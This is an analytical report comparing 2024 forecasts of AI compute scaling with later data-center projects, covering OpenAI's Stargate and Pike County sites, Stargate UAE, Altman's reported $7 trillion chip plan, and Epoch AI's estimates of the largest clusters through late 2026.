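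The Pike County campus, on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant, is about as large as the first seven combined. OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement there for about 8 GW of IT power, with construction running through 2032. The 10 GW figure in headlines refers to the new energy infrastructure that will support the campus (Deutscher, 2026). SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, will own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

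Nvidia has agreed to back the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW and has an option on the other 3.75 GW, according to SB Energy (2026). *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that if OpenAI left and SB Energy could find no other tenant, SB Energy would sell the site and Nvidia would cover any loss in value up to $105 billion. The guarantee applies only to completed data centers, so it does not protect lenders if construction stops halfway.

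Local approval is also unfinished. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published draft terms for up to 17 buildings and asked residents to comment before it reached a definitive agreement with SB Energy. Earlier that month, Americans voted for limits on data center construction in dozens of ballot measures. OpenAI responded by promising to pay the full cost of electricity and infrastructure for its projects, and to provide financial assurances in case it shrinks or cancels one (Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*).

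Borrowing for these sites may be expensive. The Information reported on December 1 that OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 MW of its own chips in an SB Energy data center, and that lenders had discussed an interest rate in the high teens. Reuters summarized the report in *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* but could not verify it.

### The 10 gigawatts that OpenAI reached early

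On April 29, 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW of American AI infrastructure by 2029. OpenAI had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days.

The 10 gigawatts that OpenAI says it has reached are signed contracts, Bloomberg reported. Two of the last three gigawatts came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. OpenAI had also included its projects with the cloud company CoreWeave in Stargate's capacity in 2025. The total therefore differs from the combined size of the Stargate sites, which Epoch AI put at a little over 9 GW when complete.

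On the day of the announcement, Abilene was the only Stargate site in operation, with about 0.3 GW of facility power, or 3 percent of the goal. That figure leaves out the computing OpenAI rents elsewhere. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI graphic showing that the company had about 1.9 GW of computing available in 2025. That was roughly a fifth of what OpenAI had contracted.

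By December 2026 Abilene had grown to about 1.2 GW, or 12 percent of the goal. OpenAI also has part of Microsoft's Fairwater sites. Epoch AI's latest estimates put the Atlanta site at 636 MW of IT power, and the first Wisconsin building has 369 MW. Even if OpenAI had all of both, the three sites would give it about 1.8 GW of IT power.

OpenAI's statement is accurate for contracted capacity but would be wrong for built capacity, and contracts can fall through. After OpenAI gave up its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft arranged with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900 MW, so any 2025 count that included those megawatts as Stargate capacity was too high. OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

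Contracted capacity can grow much faster than built capacity. The Pike County lease added 8 GW of IT power in one day in August, while Abilene took more than two years from land clearing to reach a tenth of that. OpenAI is aiming for 30 GW by 2030.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its most capable model in April 2026, at Abilene. Only two buildings were running then, so the run could have used at most about 255,000 H100-equivalents.

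### Stargate UAE

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that developers might build their largest clusters in the Middle East, where governments were offering money and energy. He thought an authoritarian host could steal the trained models or seize the data centers, and he wanted the clusters built in the United States or allied democracies.

Less than a year later, the American government backed a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5 GW campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 is building this first part, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In exchange for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan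 after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

The project also faces the threat of Iranian attack, a danger Aschenbrenner did not describe. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW plan, and four of them expected a network of smaller sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

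The first gigawatt is still going ahead. G42 expected its first 200 MW to start in 2026, but in late October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far the work had progressed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimated, from a satellite image more than a year old, that the first two buildings would start operating around December 1. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Limits on chip exports could delay it, since reported agreements allow G42 or Oracle about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI uses for Abilene, the first 200 MW would take a full year's allowance.

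Aschenbrenner was right that American developers would go to the Gulf, but the largest sites have stayed in the United States. If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE opens on time, the site will start with about a quarter of Abilene's IT power. Training works best when the chips are close together, so dispersing the rest of the campus makes a single Emirati cluster of several gigawatts unlikely.

### Whether any site matches the 2024 plan

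The fourth phase has a clear counterpart in the first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft announced that the building had come into operation on April 16, 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) lists it at 446,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $14 billion, and names OpenAI as a likely user. The owner, date and rough price all match the leak, so the step due in 2026 is *met*. However, OpenAI shares the Fairwater network with other customers, and the match is inferred from these features because Microsoft has not said that the building was phase four.

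The next table compares the 2024 description of the fifth phase with the four sites that come closest to it. The New Mexico cost is the 1,750 MW that Epoch AI projects for that site multiplied by Epoch's usual $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Nelson quotes the $500 billion for Pike County, an upper figure, from the New York Times in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development*.

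| | Timing | Power when complete | Cost | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate as planned in 2024 | Launch in 2028, expansion by 2030 | Up to 5 GW | Up to $100 billion | Microsoft expected to finance it |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Started 2026, complete in 2028 | 2.3 GW (IT) | $86 billion | Microsoft |
| Stargate New Mexico | Complete in 2028 | 1.75 GW (IT) | About $67 billion | Oracle owns the chips |
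| Pike County | First part in 2028, complete in 2032 | 8 GW (IT) | As much as $500 billion | SB Energy |
| Abilene | Started 2025, complete | 0.8 GW (IT) | $31 billion | Oracle owns the chips |

Fairwater Wisconsin is the closest match to the leaked plan. Microsoft owns it, OpenAI is a likely customer, and its completion date is in the spring of 2028. Its cost is slightly under the $100 billion that the leak gave as an upper limit.

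In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater would be finished by September 2027 and cost more than $100 billion. It now projects a cost of $85.7 billion and completion in the second quarter of 2028. Much of the cost difference may come from a change in method, because at the $44 billion per gigawatt of server power that Epoch AI used in 2025, the 2,263 MW in the current plan would cost about $100 billion. Microsoft has not disclosed a total cost, so the projection depends on the estimated power and the assumed cost per gigawatt.

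The 2028 date is also uncertain. Epoch AI expects the second building in February 2027, which would bring the site to 737 MW. The remaining two-thirds of the capacity is planned for nine more buildings, and Microsoft was still preparing the ground for them in May 2026. Epoch AI's date for these buildings assumes that construction will take two years.

Even if Microsoft finishes on time, Fairwater will differ from the supercomputer described in the leak. It would draw about 2.7 GW, including cooling and other overhead, roughly half the 5 GW discussed for 2030. It would also hold fewer chips. Its 4.5 million H100-equivalents come to about 1.8 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or fewer if Microsoft installs faster ones, as it probably will. The 2024 plan was for one machine, but Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites with dedicated high-speed links, so a large training run could be spread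 over Wisconsin and Atlanta.

Pike County is the only site on the list that would exceed 5 GW, but its owner and financing are unrelated to the Microsoft plan, and only a tenth of it is due in 2028. The 2028 step is *not yet due*. Microsoft can meet it only if the nine unfinished buildings in Wisconsin are running by the end of that year.

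## Sam Altman's reported $5 trillion to $7 trillion chip plan

Stargate, the supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI discussed in early 2024, would have needed millions of chips. TSMC was making the chips for Nvidia, the leading supplier. Altman thought the world needed more chip factories than anyone was planning, and during the Stargate talks he was asking governments, investors and chipmakers to pay for them.

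### What the Wall Street Journal reported

In January 2024, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* that Altman was raising money for a network of factories because he expected the shortage of AI chips to last. He hoped at the time to raise $8 billion to $10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024). On February 8, the Wall Street Journal reported that the project would cost several trillion dollars, according to people familiar with the plan. Only one of them gave the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

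Existing chipmakers would run the factories, and OpenAI would be a major customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*, Altman wanted to raise the money in the Middle East and hire TSMC, preferably for factories in the United States. The partners might also borrow money. Altman had reportedly met Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's security chief, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was also involved.

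### What the money was for

The Information reported that Altman had privately told people $7 trillion was the total all participants would need to invest over a period of years, including land and power for data centers as well as chip manufacturing. Much of the coverage a week earlier had treated the figure as a fundraising target.

Neither Altman nor OpenAI publicly confirmed the number, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks $7 trillion for new AI chips*. Altman wrote on X only that the world needed more factories, energy and data centers than people were planning to build. In September 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company had never pursued investment plans in the trillions. She said that, at most, such a sum might be needed over several decades, according to heise's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*.

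Her denial does not fit well with other people's accounts. Nine people close to the discussions described them to the Times, and Metz and Mickle report in *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity* that Altman had proposed a multitrillion-dollar effort to investors, chipmakers and officials. According to a passage of the article that a forum user, brucethemoose, copied into a post, two people briefed on Altman's visit to TSMC said he told its executives that 36 factories and additional data centers would take $7 trillion and many years. Altman therefore seems to have used the number himself, but as the total cost of a long construction program that many parties would pay for.

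Only a small part of the money was for making chips. Metz and Mickle put the cost of a factory at up to $43 billion, so the 36 factories would cost at most about $1.5 trillion, leaving more than $5 trillion for data centers, power and everything else.

### How large the sum was

Chipmakers sold $527 billion of chips worldwide in 2023, so $7 trillion equaled about 13 years of sales at that rate. Forecasters expected sales to reach $1 trillion a year by 2030. Chip-manufacturing equipment sales were about $100 billion in 2023, so $7 trillion would cover about 70 years of purchases at that rate.

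Aschenbrenner put the cost of a TSMC Gigafab, a large chip factory, at about $20 billion. At that price, $7 trillion would buy 350 of them, and at $43 billion each it would buy about 160. Nover's *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star* quotes an estimate of 300 from Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group.

None of these numbers makes sense as a plan for factories alone. A Gigafab processes 100,000 wafers a month, so 350 of them would process 35 million. Aschenbrenner estimated that TSMC could process about 400,000 a month in 2024 on its three most advanced generations of technology. At his figure of 35 H100s per wafer, the 350 factories could make almost 15 billion H100s a year, while his forecast for 2030 was many hundreds of millions.

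Aschenbrenner's estimate for the factories themselves was much lower. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that supplying hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of new Gigafabs, plus a large expansion in memory, packaging and networking equipment. He thought all this could cost more than $1 trillion, close to the price of Altman's 36 factories.

The $7 trillion is easier to defend as a total for the whole industry. Aschenbrenner noted that many people had mocked the number, but thought it "seems less crazy if you run the numbers". If the years missing from his table of worldwide AI investment follow the same growth as the rest, the running total reaches about $4 trillion by the end of 2028 and $8 trillion by the end of 2029. The $7 trillion would then cover about six years of AI spending by all companies and governments, including data centers. The two forecasts agree, but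 that doesn't show that either is correct.

That autumn Son gave a larger number, saying that AI more capable than people would require $9 trillion of investment, 400 GW of power and 200 million chips, according to Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO*. That is $45,000 per chip and $22.5 billion per gigawatt. An AI data center cost somewhat more than that per gigawatt to build in 2025. By July 2026 he was estimating almost $5 trillion a year for data centers, chip production and energy, Fortune (2026) reported. Son gains if others believe him, because his company invests heavily in AI and owns most of Arm, a chip designer.

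### The objections in 2024

TSMC's criticism mattered most because Altman's plan needed its engineers. Its executives reportedly began calling him a "podcast bro". Chief executive C.C. Wei said after the 2024 shareholders' meeting that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024).

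Wei's reason was insufficient demand. A chip factory costs nearly as much to own when idle as when full, and TSMC wanted to keep its factories at least 80 percent busy. Its forecasts did not show enough orders to do that with more than 30 new factories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said that customers he did not name had asked for three, five or even ten factories, and that he could hardly believe the last number, TechPowerUp reported.

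Serfaty added that the chip industry was prone to gluts and that few people in the world could run an advanced factory. Equipment was another limit, since the newest lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, were expected to cost more than $300 million each, about 50% more than the previous generation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the sum ignored progress in chips. When an interviewer in Dubai asked how many AI chips $7 trillion would buy, he joked, "Apparently all the GPUs," according to Quartz, then said the world would need fewer computers because they would keep getting faster. In the same talk he predicted that the value of the world's data centers would grow from $1 trillion to $2 trillion within four or five years, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Tech Advances Will Keep AI Cost in Check* (2024). Altman's project would have competed with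 Nvidia, so Huang had a commercial reason to doubt it.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the request "indecent" in DW's *AI chip race* (2024) and guessed that Altman would settle for about $700 billion. He also said that $7 trillion was ten times what the chip industry had spent in its history, which is probably an exaggeration, since the industry was spending $100 billion a year on equipment alone. In the same article, Dylan Patel, the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, said that AI that could outdo people at everything would cost hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars.

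Some critics thought the plan would do harm even if Altman could raise the money. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face warned about the water and rare minerals that the factories and data centers would use, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked why anyone should commit so much to one approach to AI. Altman replied that people could work for the future or "write Substacks about why we are going [to] fail" (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*).

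A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten accepted that training AI might come to cost trillions of dollars but objected to the plan on safety grounds. Each generation of OpenAI's models had cost roughly 30 times as much to train as the one before, so a model three generations after GPT-4 might cost $2 trillion. But Altman had earlier defended OpenAI's fast pace as a way to avoid a "compute overhang", a stock of unused chips that would let AI improve suddenly once developers decided to use them. If developers always trained the largest model that existing chips allowed, progress could go only as fast as the chip supply, which grows slowly. Spending trillions to expand the supply quickly would remove that limit. The post predicted that Altman would not get the money and that many companies would build the capacity piecemeal over decades.

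American officials worried about giving a Gulf state influence over chip supply. US companies needed licenses to export some chips to the UAE, and lawmakers suspected the Emirati company G42 of dealing with blacklisted Chinese firms. G42 later became OpenAI's partner in Stargate UAE.

### Whether anyone built the factories

There is no public sign that the partnership was ever formed. By September 2024, Altman had cut the plan to hundreds of billions of dollars and decided to begin with data centers in the United States, according to Metz and Mickle. It was still unclear who would pay, and for what. Four months later, the Stargate company announced its $500 billion plan to fund data centers and leave chip manufacturing to others.

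The Gulf factories were not built either. Wu (2025) reported in June that TSMC was considering a complex of six factories in the UAE, but that Wei had said the company had no such plans because it had no customers in the region.

OpenAI's later efforts on manufacturing have been much smaller. In November 2025, Altman said the company had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories but not for data centers, according to The Star's *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). In January 2026, OpenAI asked companies for proposals to manufacture more AI infrastructure in the United States, in *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026).

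TSMC has expanded with its own money, including $165 billion for factories in Arizona. In June 2026, Wei said the company was working hard to meet all customer demand, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. The glut that critics feared had not appeared, and demand for AI chips was higher than TSMC had expected in 2024, but that doesn't prove that 36 more factories would have been full. Wei also said that slow environmental permits and a shortage of construction workers were delaying work in Arizona, so money alone would not have produced the factories quickly.

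The nearest successor to Altman's idea is his rival Elon Musk's planned "terafab", which would process one million wafers a month, equivalent to ten Gigafabs. Asked about it at the 2026 shareholders' meeting, Wei wished Musk "good luck" and said it would take a long time, according to KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*.

### OpenAI's own chips

OpenAI did enter the chip business, but as a designer. In October 2025, it and Broadcom, an American chip company, announced plans to deploy 10 GW of AI chips designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. They had signed a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before a full contract.

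The project gives OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia's designs and prices, but it adds to the demand on the same factories, because Broadcom relies on outside manufacturers such as TSMC for its most advanced chips. Deployment is at an early stage. The SB Energy data center that OpenAI was discussing in early December 2026 would use about 300 MW of its chips, or 3 percent of the announced total.

OpenAI also kept buying from other companies, and by the autumn of 2025 it had announced deals with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle, as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* noted. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in early 2026 it settled on a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment", Fortune (2026) reported.

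### OpenAI's spending commitments

In August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. That autumn he put the company's commitments at $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW, to be spent over a very long period. The Information reported an eventual goal of 250 GW. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would come to almost $12 trillion, well above the $5 trillion to $7 trillion that drew so much mockery in 2024.

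The numbers that OpenAI gave investors were smaller. In February 2026 it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030 and to have revenue of more than $280 billion by that year, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). In July, the spending figure reportedly rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). An investor presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two July figures may cover different costs or years.

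| Date | Amount | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $5–7 trillion | Factories, data centers and power, paid for by many parties | One unnamed person's estimate |
| Autumn 2025 | $1.4 trillion | About 30 GW of computing | Altman called it a commitment, but some of the deals announced that autumn were preliminary |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing costs through 2030 | Target |
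| July 2026 | $750 billion | Computing costs by 2030 | Projection |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Computing costs in an investor presentation | Projection |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | Signed contracts at face value, including upper limits | Signed, but most cancellation terms are secret |

The $600 billion figure covers spending only through 2030, so the fall from $1.4 trillion was not simply a cut. OpenAI still aimed for 30 GW by that year. Spending $600 billion to $856 billion on that capacity would come to $20 billion to $29 billion per gigawatt, which is less than it costs to build. A likely reason is that OpenAI rents most of its computing. Its suppliers pay for the buildings and chips at the start, and OpenAI pays them back over contracts that can run past 2030.

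The signed contracts are the firmest of these numbers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion for OpenAI on November 14, about a tenth of the $7 trillion reported in 2024. That total includes about $300 billion for Oracle's Stargate contract and $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud service.

OpenAI has not published a stock-market filing, so it is unclear how much of this it must pay regardless of what happens. Anthropic has published one, and it has $671.5 billion in contracts on the same list, of which AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion as non-cancelable. AIStockWire does not mark any OpenAI contract as non-cancelable. Oracle is the most exposed supplier because all of its contracts on the list are with OpenAI.

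## Cluster size: the largest AI data centers compared with the 2024 and 2026 steps

Aschenbrenner's steps for 2024 and 2026 are about clusters already in operation, so they don't include the many data centers under contract to OpenAI that will not open for years. Companies have now built data centers of roughly the size he gave for both years. The largest one in 2024 ran as a single cluster, but nobody has shown that the largest ones of 2026 do.

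### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

Owners seldom publish the size of their data centers, so most of the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates. Its researchers start with the cooling equipment, because AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Most sites remove that heat with large units on the roof or beside the building, which look like boxes with fans on top in satellite images.

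Epoch AI counts a site's cooling units and fans and measures the fans' diameter. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To estimate the site's IT power, it multiplies the heat removed per unit by the number of units and divides by an overhead factor, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

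In a second method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. It trusts this method more but can use it less often, because it needs a chip count. When the owner has not given one, Epoch AI estimates the count from the IT power, assuming that the owner installed the chips it had bought about a quarter earlier.

Power estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power. Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling equipment visible by satellite, so Epoch AI relies on permits, reported chip numbers and roof completion dates.

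The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure, within the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects for four out of five estimates. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of one building at Abilene, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

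Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent), and most of the sites in it are American. Very large sites are harder to miss because they take up more land and attract more reporting. The Chinese sites Epoch AI has examined are much smaller. Its *AI data centers* summarizes a November 2026 study that put Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

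### The 2024 step

Aschenbrenner's 2024 step is a cluster with 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 100 MW and costs billions of dollars. Musk's xAI built a cluster of that size that year in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), work began on April 24, 2024, and the site had 25,000 H100s by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2. By then it had 139 MW of IT power and had cost about $5.3 billion.

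The chip count is the same as his, and the cost is close to the $5 billion that his inputs give. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.4, the site needed about 195 MW of power, nearly twice what he assumed but still well within the margin for the step.

The 2024 step is *met*. There is good evidence that Colossus 1 worked as one cluster. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that xAI and Nvidia described it as the largest single coherent AI training cluster in the world. By February 2025 it had 200,000 chips, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them.

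Google was close behind, or slightly ahead for a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024.

Meta had 350,000 H100s, far more than either company had in a single cluster, but they were spread out. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) mentions existing Meta data centers retrofitted with 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI had assumed these were five buildings at Prometheus, Meta's new site in New Albany, Ohio, until an industry expert corrected it in April 2026. All 129,000 in one network would have been enough for the 2024 step, but there is no sign that Meta connected them. Epoch AI believes Prometheus uses Nvidia's newer B300 chips, so Meta's largest site did not grow out of the H100s it owned in 2024.

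### The 2026 step

The 2026 step is ten times as large as the 2024 step, at 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in IT power, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which xAI began building in Memphis in 2025, had 946 MW, and Abilene had 824 MW. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the site now leads in power as well. The increase is about half of what Epoch AI had expected the site's third building to add in February 2027, and part of that building may have opened early.

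The next table lists the five largest sites by IT power. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for the Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sites and by 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it is Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW for each of eight buildings. The cost of Colossus 2 is based on Epoch AI's usual price per gigawatt.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power | Facility power per H100-equivalent | Estimated cost |
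|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | 1.2 kW | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 1.5 kW | $39 billion |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,180 MW | 1.2 kW | $31 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 810 MW | 1.1 kW | $26 billion |
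| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 760 MW | 1.0 kW | $24 billion |
| Aschenbrenner's 2026 step | | | 1,000,000 | | 1,000 MW | 1.0 kW | Tens of billions |

Colossus 2 and Abilene have passed the step in both computing and facility power, and New Carlisle has passed it only in power. The other two sites are within 25 percent of the step on every measure.

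The figures for Colossus 2 are among the better supported, because Epoch AI could use the stock-market filing of SpaceX, whose AI division, SpaceXAI, now owns the site. In it, SpaceX gave chip numbers and server power for three stages that add up to about 440,000 Nvidia processors and 830 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) found that in June the site had enough cooling equipment for about 850 MW and enough generating capacity for about 900 MW of IT power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* separately counted about 1.3 GW of generating capacity for the site, which matches the facility power implied by Epoch AI's June estimate. Running the 1.7 GW of November would take more generating capacity, and Cleanview noted that more was under construction.

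The best evidence for New Carlisle is a public statement from October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That fits the seven buildings Epoch AI believed were open. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the site at 910 MW of IT power in March 2026. The last increase, to 1,037 MW, is inferred from how long a building usually takes to open after its roof is complete.

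The Prometheus figure has the weakest support. The site consists of tents, rented data centers and ordinary buildings spread across a business park. On August 31 a drone with an infrared camera filmed six of the tents, and four had warm roof vents. The gas plant next to them was running at 69 percent of its capacity, which is also consistent with four of the six being in use. From this evidence, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimates 471 MW of IT power for the site. The 676 MW in the table is based on the assumption that two gas plants were fully running by November 30, as planning documents had indicated.

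The rumored Kuwaiti site that Aschenbrenner cited does not seem to have been built. Epoch AI's June 2026 list includes sites in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal, but none in Kuwait. The list covers only part of the industry, but a site with the rumored 1.4 million H100-equivalents would be hard to miss, since it would now rank second in the world for computing power.

### Power per unit of computing

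Aschenbrenner's constant figure of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent was much too low for 2024, when Colossus 1 needed about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 for the computing hardware alone and 1.95 with overhead. The figure is nearly right for 2026, since the four sites with Nvidia chips need 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts. New Carlisle needs 1.5 because Amazon's Trainium2 does less computing per watt, so for much of November the site had the most power but not the most computing capacity.

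Energy efficiency improved by about 25 percent a year from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, slower than the 34 percent that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading AI supercomputers. Partly for that reason, a million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips needs 1.0 to 1.2 GW in 2026, more than the 0.8 GW that the 34 percent rate suggested. If chips keep improving, Aschenbrenner's constant one kilowatt per H100-equivalent will still overstate the power needed in later years, but by less than the 34 percent rate implied.

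For most sites this comparison is partly circular, because the result depends on which chips Epoch AI assumes the owner installed. Colossus 2 is the best test, because SpaceX disclosed both its chips and its server power. Those figures work out to about 0.75 kilowatts of server power per H100-equivalent, or 1.2 kilowatts after adding Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling.

### How fast the record has grown

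The table below lists the main holders of the record for computing at one site, using Epoch AI's latest estimate for each date.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
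| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Cottier (2026), in the Epoch AI analysis *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, or 0.52 OOM, close to the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. Growth between the first and last rows of the table is also 0.52 OOM a year, although Cottier published the analysis in June, before Colossus 2 had passed a million.

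His growth rate looked high compared with the 2.5-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues had measured for 2019 to 2025, but growth over the last two years has matched his rate almost exactly. Two years is a short period, though, and one developer's sites account for half the rows in the table.

Epoch AI has also revised the estimates behind the trend. In June 2026 it listed Prometheus as the record holder in late February and again in late May, with as many as 760,000 H100-equivalents. By October it had cut its estimate for those months to 419,000, which means Prometheus never held the record.

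Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since the middle of 2024, which is growth of 2.3 times, or 0.36 OOM, a year. At this rate the record grows a little over fivefold in two years, whereas Aschenbrenner projected tenfold growth. Sites still reached a gigawatt on time because Colossus 1 had started at almost twice the power he gave for 2024.

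### Forecasts and announcements for 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The headline of its press release, *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), omits the "probably".

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW of facility power | Estimated date reached |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
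| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Three of the five sites passed 1 GW, between two and four months late. The date for Abilene is an estimate, because the six buildings that Oracle had handed over by September would need only about 0.9 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts that site's IT power at 636 MW, which would fall short of 1 GW even with the higher multiplier. At the pace Epoch AI currently estimates, Prometheus will not reach 1 GW until mid-2027, more than a year after the forecast date.

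Epoch AI forecast computing capacity more accurately. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site had slightly more than that by the end of November.

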